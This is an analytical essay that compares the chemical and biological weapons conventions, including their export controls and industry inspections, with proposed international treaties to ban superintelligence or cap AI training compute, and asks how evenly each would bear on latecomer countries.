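For most of the thirteen, the Arab complaint was probably a bargaining position, since they had no gas and no plans to make any. The Arab states that had built arsenals took longer to accept the ban, and not because they had come to think it fair. A war, UN inspectors and an invasion had disarmed Iraq. Arab officials and experts told Sabet, who interviewed them for the UN's disarmament research institute, that the threat of American force had pushed Libya and Syria into dismantling their programmes (*Narratives of the Middle East WMD-Free Zone*, 2023).

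Egypt's refusal makes more sense given what happened when it joined the NPT. It ratified that treaty in 1981, after making peace with Israel, and got no matching promise in return. Some Egyptians told Sabet that American officials had assured Cairo they would encourage Israel to follow, but their accounts differed on exactly what the Americans had promised. Opponents within the Egyptian government had warned that ratifying would give up leverage. Since the mid-1990s, Egypt has generally declined to join further treaties of this kind, to keep what the study calls "soft leverage" over Israel.

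In October 2000, Egypt's delegate said that the country sympathised with banning a whole category of weapons, but would consider the chemical and biological treaties only together with the NPT (UN General Assembly First Committee, 2000). Egypt has signed the BWC but not ratified it, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, and it has not signed the CWC. In a 2025 submission to the UN, it still complained of a "dangerous imbalance" in the region. The policy has failed as leverage for more than thirty years. Egyptian forces used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and some observers have suspected that the policy appealed to Egypt partly because it preserved the option of having such weapons.

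In the same debate, Israel said it would ratify the CWC subject to "regional security concerns", and pointed out that countries in the region known to have used chemical weapons had not signed. Iraq and Syria have since joined. Bashar al-Assad fell in 2024, and Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the OPCW restored the voting rights Syria had lost for using gas. An Israeli official could answer that the new government had just found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that Assad had hidden for years while Syria was a party. At the OPCW's annual conference, Israel (2025) said that it shared the treaty's values and goals, but it has still not ratified.

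Israel may also have a less public reason for not joining. Zanders suggests that its chemical, biological and nuclear research sites are close together or even share facilities, so inspectors looking for chemical weapons might learn about its nuclear weapons. A country without a nuclear programme would not face this risk. However, the treaty lets governments shield sensitive equipment during inspections, and India found a way around a similar problem with its defence laboratories.

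Israel could make the Arab argument in reverse. It has several possible enemies with far larger populations, and its leaders see nuclear weapons as protection against all of them at once. Zanders doubted that Israel would have given up its nuclear weapons even in exchange for Syria's chemical ones, because it would still have faced Iran. So if Israel joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state, that treaty would also have unequal effects, with Israel giving up more than the other side. The Egyptians in Sabet's study rejected this argument, saying that Israel already had superior conventional forces and that no neighbour threatened its existence. An equal ban on one type of weapon cannot settle this dispute because the two sides disagree about which weapons to count.

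### The right to trade

The second unequal effect is on peaceful chemistry and biology, which often need the same ingredients as weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink and dyes and can be turned into mustard gas in one step.

Both treaties contain a promise about trade. Article XI of the CWC requires parties to carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development. Parties have a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and know-how for peaceful purposes, and may not keep trade restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the treaty. Article X of the BWC contains a similar promise about biological materials and equipment, in vaguer terms and without the rule against trade restrictions. These promises are much of what a country that never had these weapons gets in return for signing.

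The other arrangement is older than the CWC and separate from it. In 1985, after Iraq had made poison gas with chemicals bought largely from Western companies, Australia invited other supplier countries to coordinate their export rules. This became the Australia Group, an informal club with no treaty. In December 1988, its 19 members agreed to add thionyl chloride as the ninth chemical on their control list and kept a longer warning list of 35. The group now has 42 countries and the European Union as members, and its lists cover many more chemicals as well as germs, toxins and equipment. Most members are rich, and they do not include China, Russia or any African country.

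Members license these exports rather than ban them. A company needs a licence from its government to sell a listed chemical abroad, and officials look at who is buying it and why. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree to consult it before approving essentially the same one. A buyer refused in Germany may therefore struggle to get the chemical from Japan.

Developing countries saw the problem before there was a treaty. At the Paris conference, India's foreign minister, Natwar Singh, said that his country could not accept a ban on exporting the ingredients of chemical weapons, because it would favour "certain countries" with "vast stocks of chemical arms". Countries that already had such stocks did not need to import the ingredients. Kamal opposed export controls for the same reason, and also feared that they would keep ordinary chemical technology from countries that needed it.

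The complaint became stronger once the CWC was in force. A country could sign on equal terms, declare its factories and let inspectors in, and a group of supplier countries could still treat its orders as suspect under rules it had no part in writing. Australia had tried to calm these fears in August 1992, when it said in Geneva on the group's behalf that members would review their controls with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied with the treaty. Those controls are still in place more than thirty years later.

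The suppliers have a serious defence of their export controls. Article I of the CWC and Article III of the BWC forbid every party to help anyone make the weapons, and a government can hardly keep that promise without knowing what its companies sell. Article XI of the CWC protects trade for peaceful purposes, so refusing a sale to a weapons programme does not break it. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 also required every country to have its own export controls.

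Libya is the suppliers' best example. In January 1989 it was finishing a factory at Rabta that it said would make medicines. German newspapers reported that a Belgian shipment to Libya in 1986 had included tank containers of phosphorus trichloride and 2-chloroethanol, both useful for making chemical weapons. West German officials at first saw no evidence that West German companies had broken the law, but within days the government was tightening that law. Libya's foreign minister told American television that his country had never planned to make chemical weapons. Zanders notes that Rabta turned out to be a large chemical weapons plant.

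MERIP drew a different lesson from Rabta, arguing that a universal ban would have given inspectors a right to look inside and given suppliers a fair rule for refusing exports to any country that refused inspection. The CWC adopted much of this idea in its restrictions on trade with non-parties. If those restrictions are enough, parties don't need the suppliers' club for trade among themselves. But membership alone did not show that a buyer was safe. Libya declared an additional cache of chemical agent only in 2012, eight years after joining, and Syria hid weapons from the OPCW for more than a decade.

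In October 1992 an El Al cargo plane bound for Tel Aviv crashed near Amsterdam. According to Zanders, its cargo included three of the four chemicals needed to make the nerve agent sarin. One was dimethyl methylphosphonate, which was on the Australia Group's control list in 1988. The chemical has legitimate uses, and nobody has shown that Israel wanted it for weapons. But after months of scandal over deliveries to Libya, Arab governments could reasonably wonder whether supplier countries' licensing officials asked the same questions about every customer.

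There seems to be no reliable public figure for how much peaceful trade the controls have stopped. Members tell one another about refusals in confidence. The OPCW reports every year on its Article XI work, as the parties asked it to in 2011, but that work is largely training and technical help (OPCW 2025). Even a full list of refusals would be hard to interpret, because some of the refused sales would have gone to weapons programmes and the list would leave out orders that companies turned down to avoid the paperwork.

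The few figures available concern the CWC's rules on trade with countries outside the convention. Since April 2000, the convention has barred parties from selling non-parties any Schedule 2 chemicals, which pose a weapons risk but also have some commercial uses. Mills found that this had little effect in the Middle East. A proposed ban on Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, would have had a larger effect, but the parties never imposed it. Israel's textile and construction industries imported 5,000 tons of these chemicals a year, and one estimate put the cost of a ban to the country at $100–200 million.

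So the economic damage may be small, but the complaint does not really depend on it. In October 2025 China's disarmament ambassador was still asking for "inclusive and shared benefits" from science and technology, in Shen (2025), *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*. India instead joined the Australia Group in 2018, although Natwar Singh had attacked that kind of arrangement in Paris. Admitting the most powerful critic enlarged the group but kept the division between members and non-members. Pakistan, whose ambassador had shared India's objection, is still outside, and India now helps coordinate controls on what Pakistan can buy.

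### Who has to open the factory gates

Inspections of civilian industry also fall unevenly, but here the countries with the most industry carry the largest burden. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) restates that every party must make yearly declarations about its relevant chemicals and plants. A country with no such plants has little to report, and fewer than half of the 193 parties have any that inspectors could visit.

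OPCW inspectors visit plants that make chemicals on the treaty's three lists, as well as factories that make none of them but have equipment that a government could use to make weapons. Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year. For 2024 and 2025 it planned 200 a year, 130 of them at factories that make no listed chemicals. It has completed more than 3,000 in total. According to the OPCW announcement in Diplomat Magazine, inspectors reached that number with four visits in different regions and found nothing wrong.

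In Britain, the paperwork involves about 350 organisations each year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals must by law answer officials' questions and let OPCW inspectors in. Anyone who wants to make or keep the most toxic chemicals needs a licence.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections reverse the pattern of the NPT's. American, German and Japanese companies have to let inspectors into their plants, while most of the world's poorest countries have no plants to inspect. Some American reluctance about the treaty in the 1980s may have come from companies that did not want inspections, as MERIP suggested at the time. West Germany's chemical industry was the first to accept full inspection.

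But the inspection burden falls mainly where the chemical industry is, and much of that industry is now in developing countries, especially China and India. The treaty also limits the burden on the largest producers. Each year, a country can receive at most three inspections of Schedule 3 and unlisted plants combined, plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 40 sites can therefore receive five inspections, or one for every eight sites. A country with 1,000 sites would be allowed 53 by the percentage, but the cap reduces this to 20, or one for every fifty sites. These are maximums, and actual inspections may be much rarer. Even so, a factory in a country with a modest chemical industry can face a much higher chance of inspection than one in a country with a very large industry, although the same formula applies to both.

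How evenly a ban affects states therefore depends heavily on what it doesn't cover. The chemical weapons ban did not restrict Israel's nuclear weapons, and it let suppliers keep choosing their customers. Similarly, a government deciding whether to sign a ban on some kinds of AI would have to consider what its rivals could still use against it and whether restrictions outside the treaty, such as limits on AI chip exports, would continue after it joined.

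## What the universal AI proposals would forbid

Some proposals for a universal limit on AI would ban superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every kind of mental work. Nobody has built it, so a government could agree to the ban without giving up anything it has. Other proposals would cap the computing power used to train a model, and dozens of existing models exceed the proposed limits. A cap would therefore raise the question of what should happen to those models, as the CWC's negotiators had to decide what to do with existing stocks of gas.

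### Banning what nobody has

In October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed. The call was a single sentence and left the details open.

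The founder of the campaign group ControlAI has since filled in a few of them. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a treaty requiring every party to do the same. Parties could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any outsider that tried to build it. In the same month, a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommended that Britain start with a domestic ban and then build a coalition for a global one.

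Both pieces rest on the claim that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. If that is right, no country would give up anything it should want under the ban, and India's old complaint about the NPT has no equivalent here. But a government that expects its own companies to build superintelligence and keep it under control would see the ban as giving up something enormously valuable. Only a few governments are close enough to expect this, so the countries leading in AI would have to give up the most.

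A ban on superintelligence alone would also be fairly favorable to latecomers. Less capable systems would stay legal, so a country that is years behind could keep improving its models until it reached the same limit as everyone else. The leaders would reach that limit first and profit in the meantime, but they could not extend their lead indefinitely.

The closest precedent is the ban on blinding lasers. Governments adopted it in 1995 as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms that cause needless suffering. Parties may not use "laser weapons specifically designed" to blind people permanently, or transfer them to anyone. The United States and China had been developing such weapons, but no army relied on them, so the protocol could treat every state alike without making any of them destroy an arsenal. Scher and colleagues cite the ban as a case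 where governments stopped a dangerous technology before it arrived, unlike the NPT, which contained one that already existed.

States gave up little under the ban on blinding lasers because it was narrow. Armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can blind somebody by accident. The ban also covers only use and transfer, so a party may still develop and test the weapons. Scher and colleagues think a ban on superintelligence would have to be broader. A company might train a superintelligent model without meaning to and find out too late, whereas an engineer who builds a blinding laser knows what it is for. Their draft therefore also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, which covers a lot of what the leading companies do every day.

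A ban on one use of AI would be even easier to apply equally. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive made this request in September 2026. The BWC already forbids every party to make biological weapons by any method, so a ban on using AI to make them would not restrict any legitimate activity. It would also leave the leaders in AI free to train models of any size, so it would do little to address worries about superintelligence or about falling behind.

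### Banning a scale of work

The Scher draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which an inspector can hardly test for. The researchers who wrote it, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They use the amount of computation as a stand-in because inspectors can measure it in advance. In practice, a written ban on superintelligence, which nobody has, therefore becomes a ban on computation at a scale some companies already use.

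In 2023, Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty around a compute cap, which they called the Moratorium Threshold and set at 10^24 FLOP. Each party would have to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above the cap, for civilian or military purposes. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safety and security rules. The draft would also ban human-level AI, however little computation it takes.

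That list of verbs is very close to Article I of the CWC. Because it includes possession and use, it covers models that companies finished before the treaty. On this point, the Miotti and Wasil draft resembles the chemical ban more than any of the later proposals do. The draft would enter into force after two ratifications, whereas the CWC needed 65.

The Scher draft uses the same figure of 10^24 but applies it to training only. It has three tiers:

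- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking or telling the authorities.
- From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run beforehand, show inspectors the code and data, and wait for written approval. It may use only methods on an approved list, and the agreement's technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal unless the technical body grants an exemption.

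People could keep using models that existed when the agreement began, but a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of them.

The lower tiers are meant to leave hobbyists and small laboratories alone. Any group of more than 16 H100 chips would have to be kept in a declared building where inspectors could check how the chips were used. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but not the ban.

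The top tier's threshold is well below the amount of computation companies were already using to train models when it was proposed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had used about 3×10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and OpenAI had used about 5×10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, a model it gave away. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, and partly to allow for better training methods.

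For limits set below current levels, they cite naval and nuclear treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire thousands of warheads each. START set the same ceiling for both sides, but the Washington treaty allowed Japan only three-fifths of the battleship tonnage it allowed Britain and the United States. Japan resented the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving. The naval treaty shows that governments will cut below what they have, but its unequal limits make it a bad precedent for persuading countries that are behind in AI.

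A third proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily halt training runs above some threshold. It mentions 10^25 FLOP as the kind of figure that regulators use to trigger closer scrutiny, but does not settle on a cap. It focuses more on how to enforce one. Chips could, for example, stop working after a set amount of computation, need a new licence to continue, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. Governments would also track chips from the factory to the customer and could limit how many the factories make.

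One of the paper's authors works for PauseAI. A pause of this kind formally treats every country alike, but its effect on countries that are late to develop AI depends almost entirely on the compute threshold, which is unspecified. A threshold of 10^27 FLOP would restrict very few companies, while 10^23 would restrict even a university in Nairobi that had saved to buy some chips.

### Countries that do not sign

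A country can stay out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, though it loses some trade in chemicals. India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and eventually built a bomb. The Scher draft would give countries much less freedom to stay out.

Non-parties could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If credible evidence showed that any state, party or not, was heading for superintelligence, parties could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, destroy its data centres by force. A country that wanted to withdraw would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips before leaving. The CWC requires 90 days' notice and does not make a departing country surrender anything.

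According to the Scher draft, one superintelligent model built anywhere could kill everyone, so a treaty that let a single country opt out would be worthless. The argument is sound if that premise is true, but it changes what "universal" means. Governments are bound by the chemical weapons ban because they agreed to it, and India was proud of having agreed. The Scher draft would also apply its limit to governments that never agreed, and the council running it would at first have only the United States and China as members.

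### Restricting research

AI models improve because companies use more computation and because researchers find better ways to use it. A treaty that capped only the computation would leave the second route open, so the Scher draft also restricts research. It covers four kinds:

- methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to spread a training run over many small sites, where inspectors would not find it;
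- better techniques for manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must stop. Nobody could fund, publish, teach or host prohibited research.

Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues put the research staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and attendance at the main conferences at about 70,000, and argue that this is few enough people to monitor. They admit that a few people using ordinary computers to work on a very different approach to AI might escape notice.

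Most of the precedents the proposals give for banning research are American. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even outside the government. Until 1996 the United States controlled the export of encryption software as if it were a weapon. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed among themselves not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The chemical and biological conventions offer little precedent, because the CWC protects research for peaceful purposes, and the BWC's ban begins at development and does not mention research.

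The draft would forbid nearly all research that makes AI cheaper, which is the research a country with few chips needs most.

The authors call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" and try to keep these narrow. The draft permits and encourages work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots that do a specific job, as long as the work does not make AI more capable in general. The technical body could also exempt whole classes of training, including training for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, and let them exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

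These exemptions would spare a lot of useful work, but developing countries would probably dislike having to ask for them. A party to the CWC can decide for itself that a fertiliser plant is worthwhile, whereas anyone who wanted a large medical model under the Scher draft would have to request an exemption, which officials could refuse.

### Why a fixed cap erodes

Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI models, so 10^24 FLOP will produce a better model next year than it does now. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Chemical weapons limits don't have this problem, since a gram of sarin is as poisonous now as it was in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

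Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes effect today and training methods keep improving at that pace. After t years, a model as good as today's best legal one needs only 10^24 / 3^t FLOP to train. The table shows the results, and its last column starts from the Scher estimate that 16 H100 chips need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

| Years after the cap begins | FLOP needed to match the best model legal at the start | Size of starting-day run that a run at the cap now matches | Time to match the best model legal at the start, on 16 H100s |
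|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3×10^23 | 3×10^24 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1×10^23 | 9×10^24 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7×10^22 | 2.7×10^25 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2×10^22 | 8.1×10^25 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1×10^21 | 2.4×10^26 | 3 days |

After a little more than four years, a company that trains right up to the cap gets a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP at the start, a hundred times the limit. By then, a model that once needed the largest legal run takes less than 10^22 FLOP to train, and the Scher draft requires no approval or report for runs that small.

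Recent estimates of the yearly gain are much higher than threefold. That hundredfold change would take two years at tenfold a year, and about sixteen months at thirtyfold. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from a single paper and cut the computation needed to about a seventh, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold rate.

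Every proposal with a threshold has some way to keep it effective as algorithms improve. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that lowers it whenever a new model reaches a known level of ability with less computation than before. The Scher draft lets the technical body change the thresholds quickly, and its research ban is meant to prevent most of the algorithmic progress that would weaken them. Miotti's 2026 article offers no such mechanism, but it warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years, and gives this as a reason to act now.

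A research ban may not stop AI models from discovering methods by themselves. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues kept their controls mostly to training because they thought it was not obvious that the models then in use could speed up AI research very much. They wrote that a treaty would also have to control inference if models could automate a substantial part of AI development. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a treaty drafted today would probably need those more intrusive controls on inference.

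A cap of 10^24 FLOP mostly restricts companies with data centres. If the parties divide it by three every year to keep the same level of safety, they will soon be restricting universities and small firms and, eventually, ordinary computers. Many of the newly restricted people would live in countries that had nothing near the limit when they signed. Within a few years, their governments would be under a much stricter rule than the one they accepted, while the leading countries would have felt most of the burden at the start.

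### How far AI resembles a chemical weapon

Several of these proposals cite the chemical and biological weapons conventions, mostly for their procedures. Scher and colleagues model their surprise inspections on the CWC's "challenge inspections", in which one party can demand an inspection of a site in another's territory. They also borrow the CWC's procedure for answering suspicions, but cut the deadline from ten days to five because software moves faster than chemicals. They take only the idea of regular review conferences from the BWC, and they model their preamble on the NPT's.

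An earlier text from the same circle, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is closer to the chemical model. This companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence gives its proposed agency the same three-part structure as the OPCW. Al Ramiah and colleagues list the CWC alongside the NPT and a club of arms exporters as evidence that law, inspection and cooperation can together control a dangerous technology. Another page from the book's website, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, cites nuclear, biological and chemical treaties as precedents for verifying compliance. The biological treaty is an odd precedent because nobody verifies compliance with it. Miotti's article bases its argument on nuclear weapons alone.

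The Scher draft omits the CWC provision that India admired most, which requires states that possess chemical weapons to destroy them. This is perhaps because AI differs from chemical weapons in ways that make the requirement hard to apply.

The most important difference is that people use the same AI model for almost everything. Under the CWC, whether a toxic chemical is banned depends on its intended purpose. That test would not satisfy those who fear superintelligence, because they expect the model itself to be dangerous even if its makers only wanted it to cure diseases. Their ban would have to cover the model whatever its intended use. The chemical equivalent would be a ban on all chemical plants above a certain size, whatever they made, which India would be very unlikely to praise as a model of non-discrimination.

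The boundary is also much less clear. A laboratory can identify a nerve agent from its molecular structure, but no laboratory can tell from a file of weights whether a model is superintelligent or about to be. Even the substitute measure, training compute, needs careful definition. Miotti and Wasil count operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues convert everything to 16 bits, so they could assign different sizes to the same training run. Scher and colleagues also concede that their draft's definition of AI may be too broad and would need work to exclude spellcheckers. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* argues more generally that the most important effects of AI may appear through the systems it changes, not through "objects that can be counted or banned".

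Vague limits make equal treatment harder because officials have to interpret them. The CWC's schedules of chemicals leave officials some discretion, but a treaty that forbids whatever "materially advances" towards superintelligence would leave them much more. A small country would have good reason to fear that officials would interpret those words more leniently for a large one.

AI limits would also fall on private companies, which own nearly all the leading models and most of the chips. Armies owned the chemical weapons, so a government that had decided to give them up could order their destruction, even if people argued about the method. With AI, a government would have to stop companies from doing work on which much of their value depends, and in the United States it might have to compensate them. Scher and colleagues mention compulsory purchase as one way to bring chips into monitored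 buildings, although under their draft most owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models.

The CWC is a somewhat reassuring precedent, because governments passed the laws needed to make private chemical companies accept inspectors. But those companies kept almost all of their business. For an AI company, a cap on training would be closer to telling a drug company that it could keep selling its current medicines but not invent new ones.

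AI might be easier to control than poison gas in one respect, because so few companies can make the hardware it runs on. As Miotti points out, one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes the machines it needs, and one American company designs most of the chips. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. Inspectors could probably find a forbidden training run more easily than a hidden nerve gas workshop, at least until the runs become much smaller. However, this advantage depends on a few rich countries and their allies controlling the supply, which latecomers already complain about.

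### The openly two-tier alternative

Some people who take the dangers just as seriously think a universal ban is the wrong goal. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, proposed a strategy that treats the great powers differently from everyone else.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rely on deterrence between the great powers. If one power made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with strikes on data centres. Each power knows this and so holds back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want rivals to tell one another how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see some of what happens inside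 them.

Everyone else would be subject to non-proliferation. Governments would track high-end AI chips and stop them from being smuggled, much as they already restrict fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. They would also guard the weights of powerful models against theft. The stated target is terrorists, and every country has an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from them. This strategy also draws on the history of chemical weapons, but it adopts the suppliers' export controls that Pakistan and India attacked in 1989 and omits the equal ban that India later praised.

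They object to a moratorium because the great powers will not agree to one. Armed forces want many of the abilities that make AI dangerous, such as breaking into computers, so they are unlikely to give them up on the strength of a promise. Without good verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue itself. A rival with the means and motive can carry out sabotage without trust or a treaty.

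This reasonably describes how the United States and China behave now, and it rightly avoids promising latecomers an equality they won't get. But it gives most of them no role. Only a state that could cripple an American or Chinese data centre has any influence over what happens there. Nigeria or Pakistan could help catch smugglers and would be somewhat safer from terrorists in return, but neither could do anything if the great powers' deterrence failed.

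This deterrence strategy differs less from the Scher draft than it seems, because the Scher draft also ultimately relies on sabotage and force. The advantage of the Scher draft for a latecomer is that the leaders would also have to stop training above 10^24 FLOP. Under deterrence, the leaders would continue until a rival decided they had gone too far.

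## What the leaders would have to give up

The CWC made possessors destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, along with the plants that had made them. For an AI treaty to do the same, the leaders would need something comparable to destroy. The candidates are the weights of models above the cap, the chips that run them, the factories that make the chips, and the knowledge of the companies' staff.

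There is little in existing proposals about verifying that models have been deleted. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and sorts their enforcement measures into 34 kinds, such as satellite surveillance, export controls and kill-switches. None of the 34 is a way to check that a company has deleted a model.

### The models they could keep

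The Scher draft would let the leaders keep their existing models, however large, and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP per run. Scher and colleagues would not require deletion because developers have already published the weights of many of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them. Governments could, however, limit how much people change them.

The limit on further training is fairly tight. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it is a thousandth of the original computation. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek used roughly 10^24 FLOP to turn its V3 model into R1, a reasoning model, which was probably well over the limit. But the limit as written applies to each run, so a company might exceed it in total by training the same model several times, unless officials added the runs together.

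Scher and colleagues' count of 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP dates from mid-2025. The number must be higher now, probably well over a hundred, but nobody seems to have published a newer count at that level, though there are better figures for larger models. By about mid-2025, the research institute Epoch AI had identified 33 public models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times the draft's cap. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. The exemption would cover more models the longer governments waited. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

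This resembles the NPT's cut-off, which let countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their bombs. A company that finished a training run before the AI agreement took effect could likewise keep its model. Jaswant Singh complained that the NPT barred latecomers from doing what earlier countries had done, and the AI agreement would do the same.

But the NPT's cutoff date applies to countries, and the five that qualified under it may go on building new and better bombs. The AI cutoff would apply to models, so after that date an American company would be under the same 10^24 limit as a Kenyan one, and the Kenyan company could legally run any older model it could get. The leaders' advantage would be limited to a fixed set of model files that nobody could improve very much.

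The AI date would also be worse because companies could rush to meet it. The NPT's cut-off had already passed when governments began signing the treaty in 1968, but companies would see an AI agreement coming and would have a strong reason to finish their largest training runs first. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the Scher draft, warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments expecting a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand.

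### A hundredfold head start

Suppose a company in a leading country has already trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and keeps its weights private. After the agreement takes effect, a newcomer elsewhere with plenty of chips trains the largest model allowed, at 10^24 FLOP. The company's model has had a hundred times as much training computation. The gap could be larger in practice, because the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI.

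Open weights, which anyone can download, reduce the newcomer's disadvantage. The newcomer could download Kimi K2.5, for example, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train it, nearly six times the cap, but the model would be legal because it predates the agreement.

| | The holder | The newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest new model it may train | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
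| Further training of an older model, per run | 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Older model it can run | Its own closed model, 10^26 FLOP | An open model, about 6×10^24 FLOP |

The same rules apply to both states, and the leading state is still ahead, but its advantage in training computation has shrunk from a hundredfold to about seventeenfold.

Even seventeenfold probably overstates the difference in ability, because newer models get more out of each FLOP. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2. Grok 4, released about half a year earlier, scored 147.4, although by Epoch's rough estimate it used 86 times as much computation. The two models are effectively tied, since both scores have margins of error of several points.

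Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A year ago the lag was around three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag is longer in some fields that matter to armed forces. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. These comparisons leave out any better models that companies have not released.

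Open developers catch up in four months only because they keep training larger or better models. A cap would stop much of this training, so whatever gap existed on the day of the agreement, however short, could last for years.

The newcomer's main legal way to catch up would be better training methods. If those methods improved threefold each year, catching up would take a little over four years. The Scher draft's research restrictions are meant to prevent that improvement, so the better they worked, the longer the holder would stay ahead.

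The newcomer could also let its model work longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning can sometimes give a model trained with 10^24 FLOP an ability that would otherwise need 10^26. That could in principle offset the whole hundredfold difference. But the holder could do the same with its better model, and every extra attempt uses chips, which many countries lack.

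Open weights also depend on someone being willing to publish them. Chinese companies make most of the best open models, and their government supports releasing them. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reported that Xi Jinping urged countries in July to embrace the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. A latecomer could benefit from that policy but would have no say in whether it continued.

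### Deleting the weights

The nearest equivalent to destroying a stockpile would be to delete every closed model above the cap. Everyone would then be left with the best open model, a result about as even as the CWC's. The companies that were furthest ahead would lose the most.

Limits on AI would be extremely expensive for the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Unlike American nerve gas, AI is used to run clinics and write software, so limits would also hurt customers, including those in countries with no AI companies of their own.

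The treaty that Miotti and Wasil drafted in 2023 would in effect require deleting every model above 10^24 FLOP, because it forbids possessing them. This would include open models such as Kimi K2.5, which anybody may have downloaded.

Even if the leaders agreed to delete their closed models, they could not prove they had done so. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". The weights of the top open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying weights leaves the original unchanged.

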